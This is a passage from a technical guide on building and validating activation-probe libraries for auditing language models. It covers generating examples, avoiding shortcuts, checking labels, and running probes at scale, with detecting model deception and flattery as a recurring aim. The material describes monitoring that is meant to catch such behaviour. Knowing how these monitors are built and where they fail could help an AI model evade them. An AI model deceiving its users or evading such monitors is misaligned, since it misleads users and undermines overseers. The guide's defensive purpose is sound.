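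The auditor can also use the subtype labels to train the parent's probe on lying and flattery alone and test it on omissions, then repeat this with each of the other subtypes left out. If the probe usually catches the left-out subtype, it has a reasonable chance of catching a kind of deception that nobody has listed. If it usually fails, the "deception" entry covers little beyond its listed subtypes, and the auditor should report testing for those subtypes, not for deception in general.

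## Generating example texts for each concept

Separate probes for lying, flattery and omission need hundreds or thousands of labelled texts, and an auditor may not find enough clear cases in real conversations. A language model can write examples quickly, but it tends to leave accidental patterns in them. If it puts an exclamation mark in every example of flattery and none of the honest answers, a probe that detects exclamation marks will get a perfect score. Such a pattern is called a shortcut because it lets a probe succeed without detecting the concept.

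The risk depends on how the positive examples differ from the negatives. Some researchers use the same set of ordinary answers as negatives for every concept, while others write a closely matched negative for each positive.

### AXBENCH and its shared negatives

Wu and colleagues start from a short description of a concept, such as "biographical information about a person". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, first classifies the concept as text, code or mathematics. The researchers then pick existing instructions of that type, such as a question about why some people prefer private schools, and GPT-4o mini answers each one while incorporating the concept. Its prompt discourages copying words from the description and allows answers that don't fully make sense. If the concept were ambition, the answer to the private school question might mention a pupil who studies past midnight to get into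 medical school.

Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. The negatives are ordinary answers to other instructions, drawn from a pool that all concepts share. Concept500, the training set for 500 concepts, contains 36,216 texts, which is consistent with 72 positives per concept and a shared pool of 216 negatives. Separate negatives for each concept would have nearly doubled the set.

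Nobody chose these negatives with a particular concept in mind, so some may contain the concept they are meant to lack. For example, almost any answer would fit the concept "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

A less visible problem is that GPT-4o mini wrote the positives, while the Gemma model under study wrote the negatives. A probe can therefore do well partly by recognising GPT-4o mini's style. With difference in means, the vector for concept c is

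w_c = μ_c − μ_neg

where μ_c and μ_neg are the mean activations of its positives and of the shared negatives. Any difference in style between the two writers ends up in every vector. An auditor with many concepts can remove most of it by subtracting the average vector w̄. If μ̄ is the average of all the μ_c, then

w_c − w̄ = (μ_c − μ_neg) − (μ̄ − μ_neg) = μ_c − μ̄

The shared negatives cancel out, so the new vector contrasts the texts for one concept with the texts the same model wrote for all the other concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors use the same comparison.

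The negatives also need to match the positives in genre. Wu and colleagues drew the instructions for negatives from all three genres, and 70% of those instructions were text. If the negatives for a programming concept are mostly prose, a probe for error messages can score well by detecting code of any kind.

### Hard negatives from other senses of a word

Wu and colleagues use hard negatives only in the test set. To make them, GPT-4o mini lists up to ten common words related to the concept and finds another meaning of each. It checks that this meaning has nothing in common with the concept, then writes an answer that uses the word in that sense. For the concept of ambition, the word "drive" could lead to an answer about a hard drive.

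These examples don't test the boundary of the concept, because the checks reject any meaning that overlaps with the concept even slightly. An auditor has to write near misses separately, such as a text about a man who daydreams about winning the lottery.

The table shows how well several methods detected the 500 concepts at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column adds 3,600 ordinary negatives, so only about 1% of the texts contain the concept.

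| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.675 |
| Language model as judge | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.444 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.735 | 0.765 | 0.281 |

Counting words works almost as well as reading activations when half the texts are positive, but much less well when the concept is rare. So the activations contain useful information beyond vocabulary, though this is mostly not visible on a balanced test set. Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, so an auditor who fixes the threshold in advance would probably get lower scores.

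Fewer than 144 examples per concept may be enough. Wu and colleagues tested 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts with ReFT-r1, their method for training one vector to both detect a concept and steer a model toward it. Performance levelled off above a certain number of examples.

### From 500 concepts to 16,000

The recipe costs under a cent per concept, so it is easy to extend. Concept16K applies it to 15,582 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and 16,000 for Gemma-2-9B, with more than 1.1 million training texts for each model. These texts are shorter, limited to 64 tokens.

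The concept names come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder features described by language models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A library of 16,000 such entries can still lack one for insincere praise. The list also has near-duplicates, such as one entry for error messages about system calls and file operations and another for errors and warnings about file or access problems.

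The large set let Wu and colleagues produce vectors for new concepts without writing examples. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description alone, then tested it on 500 concepts held out of training. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the predicted vectors had an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.965 for vectors trained on examples. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.965 and 0.966. Near-duplicates may have helped, since a held-out concept about file errors has close relatives in the training set, so a behaviour unlike anything on the list would be a harder test.

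They also learned a linear map that converts concept vectors from one Gemma model to the other. Vectors converted from the smaller model to the larger one had an AUROC of 0.974, slightly above the 0.966 for vectors trained directly on the larger model. In the other direction, converted vectors had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.965 for those trained directly. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse a library's vectors in a related model, but learning the map requires thousands of concepts that have vectors in both models.

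Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) later reused the texts in *MetaSteer*. They trained a steering method on two versions of Concept16K, treating texts with a concept as preferred answers and texts without it as rejected ones. Any shortcut in the examples can carry over into models trained this way.

### Paired sentences from one template

Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto worked harder to make positives and negatives similar. They began with 30,000 templates, each one to three consecutive sentences from Project Gutenberg e-books. They had used GPT-4o to filter out passages that were incoherent or not about people. None of the templates was written for a particular concept, so the same collection can be used for any concept about people.

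For each template, GPT-4o writes a positive example from one prompt and a negative example from another. Both prompts contain the concept's definition and an instruction to keep the template's sentence structure but change its meaning. The sentence about Jake's million followers and its partner about Sarah both use the structure of this line from a novel: "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. The setting changes every five examples, from the workplace to sport, politics, music and so on, to make the texts more varied.

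GPT-4o does not always follow the prompt, so the researchers use another prompt to relabel every example according to the definition. They keep a pair only if its two labels are opposite. This prompted classifier was right on 92% to 98% of human-labelled examples, depending on the concept.

The last filter removes pairs in which either sentence names the concept or a close synonym. For ambition, it searches for words containing "ambit" or "aspir". For envy, it searches for "env" or "jealous", which may well discard some sentences about envelopes and the environment. This loses a few examples but creates no imbalance, because the filter removes both sentences in a pair.

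The finished sets contain 8,296 examples for the concept of investigation, 10,270 for democracy, 11,854 for ambition and 15,350 for envy. At the last layer, the ambition probe classified 92% of test sentences correctly in Llama-3-8B, 90% in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### What the control tests can rule out

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might learn the task by itself, even if the model's activations contain little that is specific to the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked for this by randomising either the labels or the input tokens during training, and accuracy on the normal test set fell to around 50%. They also compressed the activations before training so that the probe had fewer weights. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe with 40 weights was still 78% accurate, compared with 91% for one with all 4,096.

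Neither test rules out a shortcut. Random labels destroy every regular connection between text and label, so a probe that relies on start-up vocabulary would fail on them just as a probe that detects ambition would. A shortcut can also be simple enough to need only a few weights.

Another of their results suggests that much of the difference between the positive and negative examples is in their vocabulary. They averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to each token before its first layer, where no token's vector yet depends on the others. A probe on this average identified ambition with 87% accuracy. The shared template controls the structure of the two sentences, but GPT-4o chooses the words, and the published positives often mention milestones, mentors and people who want to excel.

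For a harder test on longer texts, Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present only in the two sentences linking the paragraphs. They then applied the ambition probe to the activation at each word. Averaged over the stories, its output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below 0.5 elsewhere. A probe on the running average of the activations did not show this pattern, because two sentences have little effect on an average over a whole story. The activation at the latest word is therefore better for locating a concept in a long conversation, even though averaging worked better on single examples at most layers.

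### Adding an instruction to ordinary statements

Beaglehole and colleagues avoid writing new texts for each concept. Their paper, now titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts, famous personas and fondness for particular places.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use the same recipe and describe it in detail. They take 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and prompt the model for its thoughts on each. They put an instruction before half of the statements, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. These prompts are the positives, and the other half are the negatives. To add a concept, an auditor only has to write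 one new instruction.

The number of example texts can be smaller. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes using 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others for the concept "conspiracy theorist". According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the method found and steered a concept with fewer than 500 training samples in under a minute on one graphics processor.

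A probe trained this way compares a model that has adopted an attitude with one that hasn't. This is useful for auditing behaviour, such as checking whether the model itself is acting like a conspiracy theorist. It may be less useful for finding documents about conspiracies, which a model can read without taking on the role.

Every positive example begins with an instruction to play a role and no negative does, so the probe may respond to any such instruction. An auditor can fix this without generating more texts by using other concepts' positives as negatives. For fear of marriage, these could include "play someone who loves Boston" and "play someone who is afraid of insects", so that the probe has to distinguish between roles.

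There is some evidence that the vectors capture more than the English words of the instruction. Beaglehole and colleagues report that the vectors transfer well between human languages, and UC San Diego mentions Chinese and Hindi among the languages where steering worked. The researchers also found that predictors built on concept representations detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the output directly.

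### Where in the prompt to read the activations

The same examples can give a good or a useless vector depending on which token supplies the activations. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared four tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, all from the formatting at the end of the prompt that marks the start of the model's turn. They measured how many concepts they could steer successfully with each. They steered 74.5% of the fears and 72.5% of the moods with the token that opens the turn's header. With the token that closes the header, which the original study used, they steered 10.3% of the fears and 99.0% of the moods.

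Their solution is to select, at each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction. Attention is how a model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. This selection raised the average across the five classes from 49.3% with the closing token to 78.2%.

They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention from the token to the instruction. An instruction may affect the model strongly in some prompts and hardly at all in others, so labelling every prompt with the instruction as 1 introduces errors. With this change and automatically chosen layers, they steered about 95% of the 512 concepts.

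These are steering results, and detection may depend less on the choice of token. Wu and colleagues found that their linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Even so, an auditor who finds no usable vector for a concept should try other tokens before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

### One entry per word

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses about 40,000 words as concepts and has a language model generate sentences for each. The resulting vectors form a dictionary, and the method describes a new activation as a combination of a few entries. The other words partly serve as negative examples, because "career" and "ambition" compete to account for the same activation.

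A word list is quick to compile, but many words are ambiguous. Sentences for "drive" may be about motivation, cars or computer storage, and their average can fall between the three. Few single words describe a behaviour such as praising an idea the speaker considers bad.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called the template lens, which covers about 12,700 words. Each passage stops just before its target word would appear. For "ambition", a passage might describe a junior clerk who plans to run the firm by forty and end with "everyone in the office admired her". A probe at the last token therefore can't succeed simply by recognising the target word. The activation there reflects what the model is preparing to output next.

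The concept vector is a whitened mean difference, which adjusts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The standard formula is

w_c = Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ)

Here μ_c is the mean activation over the passages for word c, μ is the mean over all passages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation value varies and which values vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the word.

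Suppose a toy model computes two numbers that vary independently. The first depends mostly on grammar and has a variance of 9, and the second has a variance of 1. Passages for "ambition" lie on average at (3, 2) from the overall mean. The plain difference in means is therefore (3, 2), which gives these passages an average score of 13. But an unrelated passage at (6, 0), where the grammar requires a noun, scores 18. Whitening divides each number in the vector by its variance, so the vector becomes (0.33, 2). The ambition passages now score 5 on average, and the unrelated one scores 2.

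Whitening needs a lot of data because, with 4,096 numbers per token, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few dozen passages per word can't determine them, so the estimate has to pool passages from many words. Directions with very little variance are a particular problem, because dividing by a small, badly estimated number magnifies noise.

A vector of this kind detects that the model is close to saying a word, which is narrower than detecting the concept. A story can be about an ambitious clerk even when the next word is "the", and a model that is about to define "ambition" for a student may not be dealing with an ambitious person. The same paper's main tool, the J-lens, needs no example passages for each word, but it covers only single-token words.

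### Building an entry for ambition

A library entry can combine the best parts of these recipes. Take ambition again, in texts about people.

The first step is to define the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues drafted a definition, then had a language model write examples without seeing it. Each researcher labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. They then added anything they had relied on that was missing from the draft, and removed features that turned out not to matter. Two or three rounds of this process were enough.

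One of the published sentence pairs for ambition imitates a line about a woman who spends a day and a night baking bread. In the positive sentence, a woman inspired by the start-up community works day and night on innovative apps. In the negative, a woman spends an evening and a morning sorting family albums. The structures match well, but the positive is about technology and the negative is about family. In another pair, the positive is about the founder of a start-up and the negative is about an elderly visitor to a gallery. If pairs often differ in topic like this, a probe can pass the test by separating start-ups from everything else.

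Suppose a toy model computes two numbers per sentence, one for start-up topics and one for ambition, and we want a probe that detects ambition. The positive examples all lie at (4, 2) and the negatives at (0, 0). The difference-in-means vector is therefore (4, 2), which gives the positives a score of 20 and the negatives 0, with a threshold of 10 halfway between. The probe classifies all of these examples correctly. But a sentence about an idle afternoon at a start-up, at (4, 0), scores 16 and is a false positive, while a sentence about ambition in a family setting, at (0, 2), scores only 4 and is missed.

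To find such a shortcut in a real set of examples, the auditor can train a classifier that only counts words. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the auditor can inspect the words with the largest weights for each class. Finding "apps", "startup" and "founder" for one class and "albums" and "niece" for the other would be a clear warning that the two sets of texts differ in topic.

The remedy is to write four sentences for each template, so that both topics occur with both labels:

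| | Ambitious | Not ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | She worked through the night to make her app the best in the country. | She opened the app at her desk and read the morning's messages. |
| Family | She worked through the night to trace the family back further than any historian had. | She spent the evening looking through the albums with her niece. |

In the toy model, the positives now lie at (4, 2) and (0, 2), with mean (2, 2). The negatives lie at (4, 0) and (0, 0), with mean (2, 0). The new vector is (0, 2), so the topic no longer affects the score. All the ambitious sentences score 4 and all the others score 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

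The table still contains a shortcut, since both ambitious sentences mention working through the night. Another round could add a nurse on a night shift who just wants to get home, and a pianist who practises for an hour every morning to win a competition. The auditor repeats the word-count test after each round. The test's accuracy need not fall to 50%, because some words are real evidence of ambition, but it should not depend on any single topic or phrase.

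The set for a concept such as ambition also needs hard negatives. Some use related words in another sense, such as a hard drive or a steep climb. Others come close to the definition without meeting it, such as a man who hopes to win the lottery. A probe trained only on unrelated negatives may not learn to exclude these cases. The auditor should train on some of the hard negatives and keep others for testing.

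Finally, a classifier labels every sentence again, and the auditor removes any group of four that contains a wrong label. All four sentences from a template should go into either the training set or the test set, since splitting them would put close copies of sentences the probe was trained on into the test set.

### Do these probes work on natural text?

Wu et al. and Abdelwahab et al. both tested their probes on generated text, so their accuracy figures may not apply to emails, news articles or real conversations. Abdelwahab et al. acknowledge that their accuracy may be misleading because the same model and prompts produced both the training and test examples. They also asked for positive examples in which the concept was "obvious in the context", whereas people often express ambition or envy indirectly.

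The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging but incomplete. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors came from generated stories but also responded to the Tylenol prompts, which looked nothing like those stories. Jafari and colleagues found that their method, trained once on generated answers, could also steer models on outside benchmarks for language and personality. That result supports using generated examples for steering, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms a probe would raise in ordinary documents.

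Ramaswamy and colleagues' concept vectors for images depended heavily on the photo collection used to compute them, and probes trained on generated text may have a similar problem. An auditor can check by training one probe on generated examples and another on natural ones, then testing each on the other's examples. If the probe trained on generated text does well on generated text but badly on natural text, more examples from the same prompts are unlikely to help.

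A probe threshold that works on the generated examples can fail on real documents just because they are longer. Concept500's answers average about 100 tokens, while a real document may have thousands. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags a text if any token's score exceeds the threshold. If each token in a text without the concept has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, the false positive rate is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000.

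For some behaviours, such as a model deceiving its user, natural positives are so rare that generated ones are the only practical choice for training a probe. Natural negatives are easy to find, so an auditor can run the probe on several thousand ordinary conversations, read the ones it flags, and set the threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate on them. Estimating how many real cases the probe misses still requires at least a small set of real positives.

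## Checking the labels and budgeting for them

A language model can write the examples for one concept for less than a cent, but a person may need an hour or more to check them. Most of the budget for a large library therefore goes to checking, and the auditor has to decide which labels people should read.

### What one concept costs

Outlining objects by hand is the slowest way to build an entry. For COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, annotators needed 22 hours to outline 1,000 objects, or about 79 seconds each, according to *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021). The main training set has 849,949 objects in 80 classes, so outlining an average class took about 234 hours, not counting the time spent finding the objects.

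*COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) used a faster method to label backgrounds such as grass and sky. A program divided each COCO image into 1,000 small regions that follow visible edges, and annotators painted over whole regions instead of tracing outlines. Labeling all 91 background classes took three minutes per image, or about 8,200 hours for 164,000 images. This is about 90 hours per class.

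Masks also need checking. *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of driving scenes, took 11,827 hours of work for 2,500 images. A second annotator checked each mask for mistakes, which took nearly as long as drawing it. For an image of medium difficulty, the masks took 3 hours to draw and 2 hours 40 minutes to check.

A probe that only predicts whether a concept appears in an image doesn't need masks. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) assumes one second to tag an image and seven seconds to draw a box around an object. At those speeds, labeling a street scene with tags and boxes takes about three minutes, compared with 90 minutes to label it pixel by pixel.

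Generated texts are far cheaper. Wu and colleagues paid under $0.00006 per example, so the 144 training texts for a concept cost at most $0.0086, or about $138 for 16,000 concepts. The actual cost would be lower because half of the 144 texts are negatives that all the concepts share.

The template lens, which computes a vector for each word or phrase from passages that lead up to it, costs a little more. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, built one for the model Qwen3.6-27B as a baseline for their own method. They report $1,500–2,000 in fees for generating text and 20–30 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Their cost table gives no list size, but elsewhere they describe a list of 38,400 concepts with 200 passages each, three times as long as the original list of 12,800. The reported 43 GiB of storage fits the longer list. According to Qwen, the model's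 activations have 5,120 numbers per token, so 38,400 vectors at 52 layers, with four bytes per number, take up 38 GiB, and the underlying lens takes another 5 GiB. A list of 12,800 would need only about 18 GiB, including the lens. Each concept therefore requires four to five cents in fees and two to three seconds of processor time, not counting the work of fitting the underlying lens.

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their automatic labeller for ambition against 360 hand-labelled texts, which is a useful benchmark for human checking. Labelling that many texts for each of 1,000 concepts would require 360,000 judgements, or 1,000 hours of reading at ten seconds per judgement. The table uses this speed and a wage of $20 an hour, both only illustrative.

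| Method | Work per concept | Time per concept | Cost per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object outlines in COCO | About 10,600 outlines | 234 hours | $4,700 |
| Background masks in COCO-Stuff | 1/91 of the work on 164,000 images | 90 hours | $1,800 |
| A small set of object outlines | 100 outlines at COCO's speed | 2.2 hours | $44 |
| Human check of texts | 360 judgements | 1 hour | $20 |
| Template lens | 200 generated passages | 2–3 processor-seconds | 4–5 cents, plus processor time |
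| AXBENCH texts | 144 texts | Negligible human time | Under 1 cent |

Checking a set of texts costs over 2,000 times as much as generating it, but the auditor pays for the check only once because later audits reuse the same examples.

### How consistent human labels are

Human labels contain errors too. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) measured labeling consistency in ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. A single expert annotated the dataset and re-annotated 61 of the images six months later. The labels matched on 82.4% of pixels. Differences in naming, such as "car" in one round and "truck" in the other, affected 6.0% of pixels. Objects missing from one round accounted for 5.9%, and differences in outlines for 5.7%.

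A few images accounted for most of the naming differences. In the median image they affected 0.3% of pixels, but in one image a large area was labelled "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert far more, on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels in 20 images. The better of the two differed from the expert mainly because they had labelled fewer objects. A unit in an image network can therefore score poorly on a Broden concept because the annotator skipped the object or called it something else.

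Caesar and colleagues avoided some of these problems by fixing the list of names in advance. When annotators choose their own names, one may write "bridge" where another writes "footbridge", and the same lawn can be "grass" or "field". Their 91 background classes don't overlap, and broad groups have a class for leftovers, such as "vegetation-other". Fixing the list takes much less work than correcting inconsistent names later, but annotators can't record distinctions that the list doesn't make.

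For abstract concepts, the main difficulty is deciding whether a text fits the definition. Four members of the Toronto team labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of labels that agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If half the labels are positive, Pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.75 means that P is 0.875, so two people disagree on one text in eight.

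The researchers then removed the contested texts, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. The GPT-4o labeller was right on 98% of the remaining ambition texts and 93% of the remaining envy texts. If it had guessed on the 37 ambition texts they removed, its accuracy on all 397 would have been about 94%. The researchers also kept revising the prompt until the labeller exceeded 90% on the hand-labelled texts, so its accuracy on new texts may be somewhat lower. Only one person labelled the texts for investigation and democracy. The labeller matched that person 92% of the time, but without a second annotator, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches were the person's mistakes.

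### Estimating the error rate from a sample

An auditor can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample. The number of checks depends on the error rate the auditor wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the size of the full set. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 5%, the chance of finding no mistakes falls below 5% at 59 checks. An auditor who checks 59 labels and finds no mistakes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 checks without a mistake. After n checks without a mistake, the limit is approximately 3/n.

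If the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The ambition labeller was 98% accurate on 360 texts, which is about 7 errors, so p is 0.019 and the formula gives an interval from 0.9% to 4.0%. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many checks. The calculation assumes a random sample, but this one excluded contested texts, so the interval applies only to texts on which people mostly agree.

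Positives and negatives need separate samples. If 1% of a collection contains the concept, a random sample of 299 texts will include about three real positives, far too few to estimate how often the labeller misses them. Texts that share a template or prompt also tend to share labelling mistakes, so the auditor learns less from ten variants of one sentence than from ten unrelated sentences.

A sample spread over the whole library can also miss a badly labelled concept. In a library of 1,000 concepts with equally large example sets, if every label were wrong for nine concepts and right for the rest, the overall error rate would be only 0.9%. Checking a few labels from every concept is a better way to find such failures. Twenty checks on a concept have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake if 20% of its labels are wrong, but only 64% if 5% are.

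### Why two language models can agree and be wrong

A cheaper check is to label every text with two language models and accept the labels they agree on. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes, but much less well if they make the same ones.

When two models make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on are less reliable. Suppose each model labels 1,000 texts with 90% accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 810 texts and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 820 texts (82%), and 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If 80 of each model's 100 mistakes are on the same texts, both are right on 880 texts and both are wrong on 80, so they agree on 960 texts (96%), and 8.3% of the agreed labels are wrong.

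Caesar and colleagues found a mild form of this effect in a test of annotation tools. One person labelled ten images twice with each tool. The two rounds matched on 98.7% of pixels with the region-painting tool, compared with 97.0% for traced outlines. But the region-painting labels were slightly less accurate, matching a careful freehand reference on 96.1% of pixels, compared with 97.3% for traced outlines. The region-painting tool set most of the boundaries, so the person repeated its errors in both rounds.

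Language models trained on similar text may share the same overly loose idea of a concept. The risk is greatest when one model both writes and labels the examples, as GPT-4o did for the Toronto sets. One published positive example of ambition describes a start-up founder as an innovator who had been pioneering technology for events and conferences. The definition requires a desire to achieve something, but the sentence only describes what the founder had been doing. A strict reader could well mark ambition as absent, while a model that associates founders with ambition would mark it as present every time.

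Using models from different developers and differently worded prompts should reduce shared mistakes, but the auditor needs human labels to measure how many remain. People should read some of the agreed labels as well as the disagreements. In the example with shared mistakes, reading all 40 disagreements would leave 80 errors uncorrected. A random sample of 100 agreed labels would contain about eight of them, enough to show that the models sometimes agree on the wrong label.

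### How label errors distort a probe's score

Wrong labels in the test set can make a probe look worse or better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. A probe that is really right on 95% of texts, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors, matches 855 of the 900 correct labels. It also matches 5 of the 100 wrong ones, in the cases where it makes the same mistake. Its measured accuracy is 86%. In general,

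measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the probe's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels.

Another probe, trained on labels from the same source, may have learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes. If it matches all 1,000 labels, its measured accuracy is 100%, though it classifies only 90% of the texts correctly. An auditor comparing the two scores would choose the worse probe.

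If the auditor doesn't know how the label errors overlap with the probe's errors, they know only that the probe's true accuracy is within e of its measured accuracy, where e is the fraction of test labels that are wrong. The Toronto ambition probe scored 92% at the last layer of Llama-3-8B. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between 90% and 94%. If 8% were wrong, the range would be 84% to 100%, which is too wide for comparing most probes.

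Positives wrongly labelled "absent" make correct detections look like false alarms, as with the missing labels in Atlas. An auditor who raises the threshold to remove these alarms will make the probe miss real cases. Reading the texts that triggered the alarms prevents this mistake.

Random label errors in training data do less harm than systematic ones. If a random 10% of the labels in two equally large classes are wrong, the difference-in-means vector becomes on average 20% shorter but keeps its direction. Systematic errors can turn the vector towards something else, and adding more examples with the same errors will not correct it.

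### Yes-or-no labels and graded labels

Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with graded ones because yes-or-no labels can introduce systematic errors when an instruction affects some prompts more than others. In their example, an instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes should change the model's answer when it is asked about its greatest fear, but may hardly change its answer about the colour of the sky.

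Suppose a toy model computes two numbers per prompt, one for fear and one for the presence of an instruction. With the instruction, the question about fear gives (4, 1) and the question about the sky gives (0, 1). Prompts without the instruction give (0, 0). Linear regression fits a vector whose dot product with each prompt's pair of numbers equals the prompt's label. If the labels for these three kinds of prompt are 1, 1 and 0, the solution is (0, 1), which detects the instruction and ignores fear. With graded labels of 1, 0 and 0, the solution is (0.25, 0), which detects fear. Tripling the number of prompts of each kind would change neither result.

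Davarmanesh and colleagues increased the number of prompts per concept from 400 to 1,200 to test the effect of more data. Their graded labels, which measure attention to the instruction, require no human work. The table shows the average steering score over the 512 concepts.

| Model | Labels | 400 prompts | 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes or no | 74.7% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Graded | 83.0% | 85.9% |
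| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes or no | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Graded | 72.5% | 84.3% |

They conclude that more data makes steering worse with yes-or-no labels and better with graded ones. Steering improved with graded labels in both models, but it got worse with yes-or-no labels only in Llama-3.3-70B, mostly because of two of the five concept classes, moods and fears. In Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no labels were clearly better than graded ones with 400 prompts and nearly as good with 1,200, so graded labels are not a safe default for small example sets.

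In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the labels mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Graded labels raised the score of plain linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%, above the 78.2% that Beaglehole and colleagues' nonlinear method reached with yes-or-no labels.

All of these results concern steering, and graded labels may help less with detection. Attention to an instruction can also be measured only when the examples contain one. For texts without an instruction, a person or a language model would have to rate how strongly the concept is present, perhaps on a scale of 1 to 5 like the one Guide Labs used for Atlas. The auditor can train one probe on the ratings and another on yes-or-no labels, then compare them on test texts that people have checked.

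### Where to spend human effort

People should spend most of their checking time on concepts where a missed detection would be harmful, and on concepts where automatic labellers disagree. Missing a case of a model deceiving its users could do serious harm, while missing a mention of gardening probably would not. Labels are most likely to be wrong where labellers disagree, although labellers can also agree on a wrong label.

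A plan for 1,000 concepts might look like this:

| Group of concepts | Concepts | Checks per concept | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed detection would be costly | 50 | 360 | 18,000 |
| Automatic labellers often disagree | 150 | 100 | 15,000 |
| All others | 800 | 20 | 16,000 |

The total is 49,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, they take about 136 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for checking 360 examples of every concept. A concept in both of the first two groups gets the larger number of checks. If the 20 checks on an ordinary concept find two or three mistakes, the auditor moves it to the second group.

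Frequent disagreement may also mean that the definition is vague. The auditor should read 10 or 20 of the disputed texts before paying for 100 checks. If the disputes are about one question, such as whether past success counts as ambition, the auditor can settle them by adding a sentence to the definition, then have the automatic labellers relabel the whole set for a few cents.

For the costly concepts, the auditor should use many of the checks to confirm positives for the test set. To claim with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 5% of cases, the auditor needs at least 59 confirmed positives, and with only 59 the probe must catch them all. Where possible, at least two people should label these texts independently. The auditor should keep the texts the labelers disagree on as a separate test set, because real cases of deception or flattery are often borderline too.

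## Running thousands of probes on a model and reading the results

Once people have checked the example sets, the whole library can run on a model without further human work. Reading the output is harder, because thousands of probes, even accurate ones, raise a huge number of false alarms when most of the concepts are rare.

### The steps of a full run

Suppose an auditor wants to check a new model on 10,000 conversations with 33,000 concepts, about as many as Atlas has. The auditor first has to choose which layers to read. The best layer can differ from one concept to another, so the auditor fits a probe for each concept at several layers and keeps the one that does best on validation examples. For its checks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

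The auditor then has to measure the chosen probe on separate test examples, because picking the best of many layers inflates the score. If 32 layers were equally good, and their measured AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.04 too high on average.

Storage is another constraint. At two bytes per number, Llama-3-8B's activations take 8 kilobytes per token at each layer, so 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens would take 82 gigabytes per layer. It's better to compute the probe scores while the model runs and keep only each probe's highest score in each conversation, which takes about 0.7 gigabytes for all 33,000 concepts.

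The full run goes as follows:

1. Fit the probes, choose their layers, and list the concepts whose probes fail on the test examples as untested.
2. Run the remaining probes on ordinary inputs and set a threshold for each.
3. Apply the probes to the conversations under audit and record every score above its threshold.
4. Convert the scores to a common scale and rank the alarms.
5. Group alarms from related concepts and read a sample from each group.
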